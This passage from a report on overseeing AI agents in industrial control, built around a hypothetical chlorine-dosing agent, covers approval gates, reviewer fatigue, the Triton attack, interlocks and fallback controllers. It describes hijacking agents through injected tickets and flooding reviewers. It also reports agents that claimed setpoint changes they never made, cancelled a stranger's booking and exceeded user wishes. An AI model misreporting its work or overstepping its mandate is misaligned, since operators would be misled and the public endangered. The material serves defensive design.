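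A rise of 0.5 mg/L matches neither kind of rule at this plant, so the gate holds it. In the design that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes, the software saves the tool call with all its values and sends the approver a request. The agent can do other work while it waits. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason and can revise its plan. A hijacked agent could use that reason to write a more persuasive request, so someone should look into repeated refusals. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise prioritizing the review of cases in which a person has denied an agent's action.

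To decide whether to approve a dose change, the operator needs to see the old and new doses, the current chlorine reading, the note that prompted the change and how to undo the change. The gate should build this display from the saved call and the plant's own data. If the agent writes the description of the change, a hijacked agent can present a dose of 2.6 mg/L as a routine correction.

The gate then records who decided, when, and what the screen showed. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined the documentation of existing agent software and found none that produces an approval record a third party could verify. After an accident, a plant using such software might struggle to prove what its operator had approved.

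An approval must still match the action when the system executes it. *ZeroGate* (2026) treats an approval as a signed pass that covers one exact action, expires quickly and works only once. Just before execution, the gate compares the action with the pass. It then records its decision and marks the pass's unique number as used in a single database transaction. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave a used pass valid.

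Pollishetty and Cargill tested whether tying each approval to an exact effect prevents its misuse, using 27,108 scripted trials and 609 pairs of attacks from AgentDojo. When approvals were not tied to an exact effect, an attacker could always swap in a different action after approval, reuse an old approval or stretch one to cover more than the person had accepted. Tying them made all these attacks fail. Scripted attacks on a known gap should succeed every time, so the result confirms that the design works but does not measure how often real attackers would try this. In the same experiments, confirming on a second device added no measurable protection over a trusted confirmation screen on the same computer. A plant may therefore gain more from a trustworthy display than from sending codes to operators' phones.

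### Which actions a person should see

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They single out resetting systems and deleting critical records as actions that need approval, and advise quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. A classification for the water plant might look like this.

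| Proposed action | Impact if wrong | Likelihood that it is wrong | Reversibility | Gate's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the analyser | None | Low | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Change the dose by 0.05 mg/L | Small | Low | Easy at the next hourly run | Allow |
| Change the dose by 0.5 mg/L | Large | Higher if a contractor's ticket prompted it | Nobody can recall water that has left the plant | Hold |
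| Set a dose above 3.0 mg/L | Very large | High, since the plant never needs it | Nobody can recall water that has left the plant | Refuse |

Whether an action can be reversed depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. An operator can lower a dose in seconds, but a plant treating 1,000 cubic metres an hour may already have sent a lot of badly treated water into the pipes.

An allow rule can also permit a harmful change made in small steps. Ten hourly increases of 0.05 mg/L would raise the dose from 2.1 to 2.6 mg/L without anyone seeing an approval request. The rule should therefore compare each new dose with the last one a person approved. Pollishetty and Cargill acknowledge that approval cannot stop effects that the policy already allows.

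The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. Injected text that gets an agent to raise the dose could also get it to classify the rise as minor. An agent that hasn't been hijacked can also misjudge an action, as OpenClaw did when it cancelled a stranger's gym booking as a test. The gate should therefore classify an action by the tool, the values and the state of the plant, regardless of the agent's assessment of how serious it is.

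A simple rule helps designers draw the line. Ask a person when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss a wrong action would cause, *d* is the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, and *c* is the cost of the review and the delay. The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. The following figures are invented.

| | Large dose change | Small adjustment |
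|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong, *p* | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Loss if wrong, *L* | $2,000,000 | $500 |
| Share caught, *d* | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average loss prevented | $1,200 | $0.30 |
| Cost of review, *c* | $20 | $20 |
| Ask a person? | Yes | No |

With these values of *p*, *d* and *c*, review is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than about $33,000. A mistake that staff can quickly undo costs less, so its *L* is lower.

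The chance of being wrong is the hardest number to estimate, because an attacker can change it. If the agent proposes a small adjustment just after reading a suspicious ticket, and *p* rises to 0.1, a review prevents $30 of loss on average, so the same adjustment becomes worth a person's time.

Review can be worthwhile and still leave a lot of risk. In the example, the reviewer misses 40% of wrong large changes, which leaves an average loss of $800 per proposed change. The rule determines whether to ask a person, but cannot establish that an approved action is safe.

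The rule also treats each request separately, although *d* falls as the number of requests grows. Suppose the agent proposes one large change and 23 small ones a day. If the operator reviews only the large one, the review costs $20 and prevents $1,200 of average loss. If the operator reviews all 24 and *d* falls to 0.4, the reviews cost $480 and prevent only about $805. A later section covers measurements of how far *d* can fall with real reviewers.

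Attackers can cause this decline on purpose by flooding the reviewer with requests. Flooding still succeeded 45–60% of the time against the system that Pollishetty and Cargill built. They used a simulated reviewer, so the figures may not hold for people, but tying approvals to exact effects clearly doesn't help when the reviewer has stopped reading. A gate could limit an agent's hourly requests and alert a supervisor when the agent reaches the limit.

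Designers can also reduce the number of requests by grouping related commands into one request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed 15 systems that pause for approval and found that most request it for individual commands or calls. This suits software developers, who can read a command and know what it does. But switching the water plant to a standby pump might take six commands, each harmless alone, and an operator who approves them one at a time never sees the whole change. The gate should request approval once for the switch and then permit only those six commands in that order.

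### Faults that make a gate weak

An approval gate provides no check if whoever requests an action can also approve it. This can happen by accident if the agent and the operators share an account. The same problem arises without AI when an engineer approves their own change. The approver needs a separate account that the agent's computer cannot use.

A gate is also weak if the operator approves a summary of the command rather than the command itself. For example, an operator might approve "adjust dose for storm" without seeing that the command sets the dose to 3.0 mg/L, which they would have rejected.

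Conditions at the plant can change between approval and execution. Suppose the operator approves a chlorine dose of 2.6 mg/L at nine o'clock during the storm, but a network fault delays the command until noon. By then the storm has passed, and the approved dose leaves 2.0 mg/L in the water, well above the target. Saving the call and executing it exactly, as *Agent-First Tool API* recommends, prevents anyone from altering the dose, but the plant would still apply the outdated dose. *ZeroGate* attaches conditions to the approval, and the gate checks that the approval is still valid when it releases the command. For the dose change, the conditions might be that the analyser is in service and that the water's chlorine use is within 0.1 mg/L of the figure the operator saw.

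Some gates execute the action if nobody answers in time, so an attacker only has to send the request when the operator is busy. If nobody answers, the water plant should instead keep the last approved dose and call a second person. During the wait, the storm water still leaves the plant with too little chlorine. This delay is part of *c* and a reason to have someone on call.

Approvals that never expire may be the most tempting fault, because they save people from answering repeated requests. The option to "always allow" a type of action turns one decision into permanent permission. Huang and Zhou note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has five permission levels, the loosest of which has no gates. Such a setting may be reasonable on a test machine, but in a plant someone may switch it on for an afternoon's maintenance and forget to switch it off.

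### Triton and the key left in the wrong position

In 2017, a forgotten permission of this kind helped attackers reach the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. The attack did not involve AI. The plant's safety instrumented system used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which have a physical key switch. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's response team for industrial systems, explains that nobody can reprogram such a controller while its key is at RUN or REMOTE. Someone first has to turn the key to PROGRAM, so the switch acts as a simple approval gate.

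Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) reports that the key was in the program position while the plant was operating. According to E&E News, the attackers compromised at least six controllers and could overwrite only those whose keys were left in that position.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public reports. By May 2017, the attackers had got into the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. They then reached the computer engineers used to program the safety controllers. On 2 June their malware, now known as Triton, accidentally tripped one controller and stopped the refinery for a week. Schneider Electric's engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the attackers kept their access for another two months. On 4 August, six controllers shut the plant down again. It stayed down for ten days and lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue.

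The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the lucky shutdown to bugs in the malware, which the controllers detected as an anomaly before moving the plant to a safe state. Nobody was hurt and the equipment survived. But the malware gave the attackers, whom the US government links to a Russian state research institute, complete remote control of the safety system. If they had then pushed the process into a dangerous condition, the safety system might not have acted to prevent an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

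Idaho National Laboratory reports that alarms from the controllers appeared on the operators' screens during the attack. The operators dismissed them because procedure required them to acknowledge these alarms only once a day. Staff have little reason to investigate an alarm they routinely clear, even when it signals a real problem.

Turning the key back afterwards would not have ended the attack. ICS-CERT found that once the malware was in a controller's memory, it accepted the attackers' commands regardless of the key's position. An approval therefore has to expire before an attacker can use it, because withdrawing it later may not stop the attack.

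The FBI recommends an alarm whenever a key is in the PROGRAM position, formal procedures for changing the position and regular audits of the keys. ICS-CERT also advises using PROGRAM only when necessary, but acknowledges that some plants must reprogram their safety systems fairly often. Even a carefully managed key would leave a gap, because turning it permits reprogramming without restricting which program is loaded. Malware already on the engineers' computer could wait for a legitimate update and send its own code while the key was turned. To close that gap, the controller would have to accept only the exact program a person had approved.

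### Two approvers and the EU's oversight rule

A second approver makes it harder for one careless, dishonest or impersonated person to let a dangerous action through. If two reviewers each catch 60% of wrong actions independently, together they catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

For the large dose change, the second review would prevent another $480 of average loss at a cost of $20.

Real reviewers are rarely independent. Two operators who look at the same false chlorine reading will probably make the same mistake, and each may check less carefully because the other is checking too. If the second operator caught only a tenth of what the first missed, the gain would shrink to $80. That would still justify the cost in this example, but the second person would be more useful doing something different, such as testing the water by hand. Small waterworks may have only one operator on shift, so the second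 approver would have to work remotely, through a connection that the plant must also secure.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and also by a human for actions with high stakes. They do not say whether one person's approval is enough. Agreement between agents may provide less protection than it seems to, because agents that use the same model and read the same ticket can be misled by the same text.

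In the narrow case of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, Article 14 of the EU AI Act bars users from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the AI effectively. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. These requirements don't include human approval of every action, so a plant could probably comply with good monitoring and a stop button. An approval gate gives stronger protection against a dose that would do harm before anyone could press the button.

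Article 14 does not apply yet. Its start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products covered by EU safety legislation, the start date is 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date for stand-alone systems (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026).

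The stand-alone category includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The water plant's agent arguably qualifies, because its failure could endanger people's health. However, its supplier could call the agent's work routine optimisation, and the plant's managers could do the same under the CISA guidance.

### Decisions too fast for a person

Some control decisions cannot wait for approval. An emergency shutdown that waited for an operator might come too late to prevent an explosion. According to E&E News, Triconex controllers stop a process without human approval once enough of them detect a problem. Slower systems can still produce too many decisions to review. K-water's models recalculate control values every one to five minutes, so approving every recalculation would mean between 288 and 1,440 requests a day.

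People can instead approve limits and modes in advance. At the start of a shift, the water plant's operator might approve a dry-weather mode that lasts until the shift ends and lets the agent choose any dose from 1.9 to 2.3 mg/L while the analyser is in service. A storm mode would permit 2.3 to 2.8 mg/L, and only an operator could switch to it. The agent could act at once within either mode, but a false report of a storm could raise the dose to 2.6 mg/L only if an operator believed it and switched modes. In dry-weather mode, an attacker who controlled the agent could vary the chlorine in the water leaving the plant only between 1.3 and 1.7 mg/L.

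Advance approval can also cover one exact action whose timing is uncertain. *ZeroGate* gives the example of a finished document awaiting its release time. An approval service signs the pass while the document waits, so the gate only has to run a quick check at release. A plant could prepare an approval for switching to a standby pump in the same way. Because the pass covers only one exact action, it would not suit a dose that must change with the weather.

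Approving a mode is harder than approving an action because the operator has to imagine conditions that have not yet occurred. But the operator can decide once, when no alarm is sounding, and can ask an engineer for help. The mode's limits offer protection only if something the agent cannot change enforces them.

The water plant's agent acts only once an hour, so there is time for a person to approve each action. But a single night operator who is also answering alarms may give 24 separate requests very little thought, and might do better to review one mode carefully at the start of the shift.

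## How well human reviewers catch bad actions

Even if an approval gate holds the right requests for review and displays them accurately, it fails when the operator approves a bad one. Long before AI agents existed, researchers measured how often people make this mistake in simulated cockpits and control rooms.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits and control rooms

Automation bias leads people to miss problems when the machine raises no alarm (omission errors) and to follow its wrong recommendations (commission errors).

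*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared how often people missed events with and without an automated aid. Eighty students each monitored gauges and a map during a simulated flight with 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it did not announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

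The aid also gave six wrong recommendations. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Tracking only average performance would therefore hide the new errors that came with the aid.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a control-room experiment with a setup closer to an approval gate. In it, 56 engineering students learned to run a simulated life-support system. The most automated aid diagnosed each fault, proposed a repair and carried it out once the student confirmed. After at least 18 correct diagnoses, it gave a wrong one, and 5 of the 14 students using it confirmed the repair. Of the 28 students whose aids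 left the repair to them, 13 accepted the same wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students with no aid, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly.

Eleven of the 18 misled students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid's diagnosis was wrong. But the misled students spent no longer than usual on each reading, while students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid. Putting the chlorine reading next to the proposed dose therefore doesn't guarantee that an operator will notice a conflict between them.

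Experience helps reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, but even very experienced reviewers miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

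Rare errors are especially hard to catch. Vigilance research cited in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* found that people get worse at noticing infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. People also detect fewer failures when a system is more reliable, according to research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. If the water plant's agent proposes correct doses for a year, the plant's operators may be poorly prepared to catch the first wrong one.

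### What people approve when an AI agent asks

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

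Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

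This is the best direct measurement so far, but it probably understates how well a plant operator would do. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own at stake, whereas an operator may drink the water the plant supplies. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, because the testers who had answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was making the AI reviewer the default.

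The AI reviewer's 89% may not hold at a plant. A command that deletes a database often looks dangerous by itself, but a chlorine dose of 2.6 mg/L is dangerous only in certain weather. In Anthropic's test of an earlier version, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

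Some users stop reviewing altogether. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, including accidents, demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses. User review was a factor in 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved a user who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved an approval request that gave too little information for a proper decision, with some reports involving both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits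 whatever code the script contains. These counts cannot show how often review fails, because people rarely publish a report when a reviewer stops a harmful action.

### Five requests a day or five hundred

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the chance that a reviewer catches a bad action as

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

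Here *ℓ* is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and *C* is how many they can handle before they tire. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every bad action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

Suppose a water company's agents propose 500 actions a day and exactly one is bad. One gate sends all 500 to a reviewer. Another sends only the five that its rules rate most dangerous, and these include the bad action on 70 days out of 100. The table compares the two gates over 100 days, first with Turan's formula and then with rates based on Anthropic's test. In the second comparison, the reviewer catches 17% of bad actions among the first 50 requests each day and 5% of those in later requests.

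| | 5 requests a day | 500 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions the agents propose | 100 | 100 |
| Bad actions the reviewer sees | 70 | 100 |
| Caught, using Turan's formula | 70 | 27 |
| Caught, using Anthropic's rates | 12 | 6 |

In both cases, the reviewer who sees fewer bad actions catches more of them. This result depends on how well the gate chooses its five requests. Five chosen at random would include the bad action on only one day in 100. With Turan's formula, the smaller gate does better only if it shows the reviewer more than 27 of the 100 bad actions.

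Turan's simulation, which used 125 actions by coding agents, gave a similar result. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only 64% of all actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which the experiments with students and radiologists contradict.

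Receiving fewer approval requests did not help people catch bad actions in one experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these excessive actions. Another group first set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it was asked about.

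Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so Yan's result doesn't refute the fatigue model, but it does show that cutting the number of requests is not enough. People in the group with written rules may have assumed that the rules had already removed the worst actions, though Yan did not test this. The groups were also not fully comparable, because Yan assigned everyone recruited later to the group with rules.

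Counting catches also assumes that reviewers agree on what a bad action is. Turan personally labelled the 125 actions as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. A language model then labelled them in the roles of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

*κ* = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is how often pairs of reviewers agree, and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often they use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If reviewers would agree on 40% of labels by chance and actually agree on 71%, kappa is 0.52.

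Turan's simulated reviewers also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. This suggests that whether an action is labelled safe depends heavily on the reviewer's tolerance for risk, though simulated reviewers can't show how much people would disagree. The water plant could reduce this disagreement by writing down which doses are wrong in which conditions.

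### Does approval protect the plant or shift the blame?

The water company's approval gate records the name of the operator who approved a harmful dose, but probably not the manager who decided that one person should review 500 requests a day. If the operator had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake, the approval did not make the water safer and mainly changed who would be blamed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a similar argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who have almost none of the means to do it well.

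Defenders of human approval can argue that these faults are specific to particular approval systems, and that clearer requests and trained reviewers would correct them. Some good evidence supports this. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Different groups saw different amounts of information.

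| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from arranging those facts around the consequence could be due to chance. Bad requests would be far rarer in real work than in the experiment, which might make reviewers less careful.

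More information does not always help reviewers. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's wrong advice 56.6% of the time, and making the aid more transparent did not significantly change that rate. The results may differ because Hossain and colleagues gave reviewers the user's own instructions, which they could compare with the request.

Training can help too. In a second experiment, Skitka told some students about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. But no training reduced omission errors. Telling students that they must verify every recommendation, adding the word "Verify" to the screen, and giving them a second crew member all made no significant difference. A parallel NASA study with professional pilots also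 found automation bias in two-person crews.

The defenders are right that a gate's design matters, but even in these experiments people accepted between a quarter and nearly half of the bad requests or recommendations. Weak review can still be worth paying for. In the earlier invented example of a large dose change, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of mistakes would prevent an average loss of $272 per request at a cost of $20. But an average loss of $1,728 would remain, so managers who relied on that approval alone would leave most of the risk in place.

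### Losing the skill to judge a request

Reviewers can also get worse at recognising mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. An operator who has not calculated a chlorine dose for a year may not know whether 2.6 mg/L is reasonable, however clearly the gate displays it.

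Manzey and colleagues found a small effect of this kind after only two hours. When they switched off the aids, students who had used either of the two less automated aids controlled the system better than at the start, as expected with practice. Students who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse. The experiment was too short to show how much skill an operator loses over several years.

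Language models may make the problem worse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation makes people less likely to work out an alternative for themselves. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. The water plant could counter this by having the operator write down a dose before seeing the agent's proposal. This would take too long for 500 requests, but it could work for one large dose change a day.

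Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and maintaining their ability to do the work themselves. At the water plant, each operator might set the dose by hand for one shift a month. This practice would also help them run the plant if they had to switch the agent off.

### How to test whether a gate works

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to document what a bank's AI agent may do and who supervises it. Under the proposal, a claim about how much the agent does on its own fails if the approval logs show that reviewers accept its actions reflexively. A water plant could apply the same test, but it would need to interpret its logs carefully.

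The rejection rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is easy to misread. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer rejects 0.1% of requests. A careless reviewer who approves the bad request and rejects one good one has the same rate. A low rejection rate is a reason to investigate, especially if staff later find mistakes among the approved actions.

Time per decision can show that a reviewer could not have read the request. An operator who approves a large dose change in two seconds has not compared it with the weather and the laboratory notes. A long decision time is weaker evidence of a careful review, because the operator may have been on the phone. The experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that it is more useful to measure whether reviewers slow down when the evidence conflicts with the proposal. An operator who takes ten seconds over every request, including those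 that contradict the chlorine reading, is probably responding out of habit.

Planting errors directly measures how often operators catch bad requests. The gate occasionally shows the operator a test request, such as a dose of 2.6 mg/L in dry weather, and discards it whatever the operator answers. The software must make it impossible for the test request to reach the pump. The errors should also be realistic, since an operator who catches a dose of 26 mg/L may still miss one of 2.6 mg/L.

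A plant needs to test its operators with many deliberate errors to estimate their detection rate reliably. If they catch 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Even if they catch all 20, they might still miss up to 14% of such errors in the long run. At one test a week, 20 tests would take almost five months. The plant should include night shifts and busy periods, because a rate measured on quiet mornings may be far too high. Attackers may also try to overload or mislead operators, so a good detection rate under ordinary conditions may not hold during an attack.

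Planted errors may also make reviewers more careful. In earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, people who had seen an aid fail during training were less likely to accept its diagnosis without checking it. But operators who expect to be punished for missing a planted error may start rejecting good requests to be safe, so the plant should also track how often this happens.

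## Automatic limits between the decision and the machine

If the operator approves an unsafe dose proposed by a hijacked agent, only fixed rules and equipment can stop it from reaching the public. Engineers used such protections long before AI, and most work the same way whether the command came from an agent, an intruder or a tired operator.

### Bounds and rate limits

The hypothetical water plant never needs a dose above 3.0 mg/L, so its PLC can reject any higher value, keep the last accepted dose and raise an alarm. This fixed limit has to be in the PLC or in a gateway that every command passes through, not only on the SCADA screen.

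The limit also has to apply to the chlorine dose, not just the pump's output. At a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, a dose of 3.0 mg/L takes 3.0 kilograms of chlorine an hour. If engineers limit only the pump's output to 3.0 kilograms an hour and the flow halves at night, the pump can still deliver 6.0 mg/L. The PLC therefore has to calculate the pump's limit from the measured flow. Buying a small pump is still worthwhile, because no command can make it exceed its capacity.

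A rate limit restricts how fast a value can change. If the PLC lets the dose rise by at most 0.2 mg/L an hour, a hijacked agent needs four and a half hours to raise it from 2.1 to 3.0 mg/L, which gives staff time to notice. But if a storm calls for 2.6 mg/L, reaching that dose would take two and a half hours unless an operator can override the limit.

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested such limits on a real test plant in South Korea that supplies a test chamber with very dry air, like that in industrial dry rooms. Language-model agents changed setpoints to try to bring the humidity or temperature into a target range. For each command, a fixed program checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything. It then checked the size of the step, the hourly and cumulative change, and the time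 since the last change. If the command passed, the program wrote the value, read it back and logged it.

The program refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen were for a setpoint that was off limits in that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the step limit. The agents still reached the target range in 12 of 14 runs. Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setpoint they could change or what the limits were, so the refusals don't show that the agents were reckless. Eleven of the 15 commands for a forbidden setpoint concerned the chilled water, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply air. The program can therefore refuse a sensible command. Nobody attacked the agents, so the experiment does not measure how well the program would withstand a deliberate attempt to bypass it.

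The program's log proved as useful as its refusals, because it showed that in at least four runs the agent reported setpoint changes it had never made. In one of these runs, the agent issued no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes and gave confirmation readings for four. An operator who relied on the agent's messages would have been misinformed about the state of the plant.

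### Interlocks

An interlock blocks or forces an action depending on the state of the equipment. At the water plant, one interlock stops the dosing pump whenever no water is flowing past it. Dosing without flow can be dangerous. At swimming pools, if the chemical feeders keep running while the circulation pump is off, chlorine gas can collect in the pipe, and restarting the pump pushes the gas into the pool area. This happens several times a year, according to AQUA Magazine's *Preventing Chlorine Gas Leaks*.

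The same dosing command is safe with flow and dangerous without it, so no check that reads only the command can get both cases right. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives a short proof. If two states of a machine require opposite answers to the same command, a check that receives only the command must give the same answer in both states, so it is wrong in one of them. A check that answers at random instead gets one of the two right on average.

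They then tested four small language models on 15 such pairs. One command set a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute, which was acceptable only if nothing was blocking the light beam guarding the machine. Without the machine's state, none of the models could reliably tell the paired cases apart, even with the safety rules. With the state, the models answered both cases correctly in 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 right, but this was guaranteed because the same rules defined the correct answers. Larger models would probably do better than these four, but there is little reason to use any language model for a comparison that a PLC can make exactly.

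Taukoor and colleagues gave the models complete and current readings, but a real interlock can fail if its flow sensor sticks. An interlock has an advantage over an approval gate because the PLC repeats the check on every cycle, so it also stops a pump that was running safely until the water stopped.

Interlocks protect best when the same ones apply to people and agents. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a coating machine run by a language-model agent, where an interlock that stops an action from the operator's panel also stops it from the agent. The gym had no such shared check, because its booking limits existed only on its website. The paper acknowledges that nobody has deliberately tried to break the coating machine's protections, and that they contain no model of the coating process, so they can protect the machine from damage but still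 let it make a useless mirror. The water plant's flow interlock has the same weakness, since it would permit a dose of 2.6 mg/L in dry weather.

Technicians sometimes have to run the dosing pump with the interlock off, for example during testing. A timer that restores the interlock within an hour keeps a forgotten bypass from becoming permanent, as the key position did in the Triton attack.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

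An agent can also cause harm through a series of doses that are each within bounds. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha's work in 2001, addresses this by monitoring where the process is heading. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, such as an AI, normally runs the process. A simple, well-understood controller stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the process gets close to a state from which that controller could not recover.

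To find that boundary, engineers look for a function *V* that measures how far the state *x* is from normal and that keeps falling while the simple controller is in charge. They then choose a level *c* so that every state in the set

*R* = {*x* : *V*(*x*) ≤ *c*}

is within the safety limits. From anywhere in *R*, the simple controller can bring the process back without crossing a limit on the way. The monitor has to switch before the state leaves *R*, so it must allow for delays.

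At the water plant, the simple controller could be a PLC rule that always doses 2.1 mg/L. Suppose the water leaving the plant must never contain more than 2.0 mg/L of chlorine, and water takes 30 minutes to flow from the dosing pump to the analyser. With the rate limit of 0.2 mg/L an hour, water that has not yet reached the analyser can contain at most 0.1 mg/L more chlorine than the current reading, provided the water keeps consuming the same amount of chlorine. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller when the reading reaches 1.9 mg/L. Without a rate limit, the agent could jump to the highest permitted dose in one command, and 500 cubic metres of badly dosed water would have passed the pump before the reading changed.

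The monitor also has to keep working if the AI is attacked. Nesti and colleagues ran both controllers on one computer split into two isolated parts. One part ran the AI on an ordinary operating system, and the other held the monitor, the simple backup controller and the connections to sensors and motors. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the backup prevented failures caused by the AI. These were small demonstrations that did not focus on security against intruders.

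Switching control back and forth too quickly can make a process unstable. A common remedy is to return control only once the process is well inside the boundary. In the design by Nesti and colleagues, the monitor returns control to the AI automatically. This makes sense if the AI has made a passing mistake, but it would give a hijacked agent repeated attempts. At the water plant, a person should find out what went wrong before the agent regains control of the dose.

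### SiLR and the overloaded power grid

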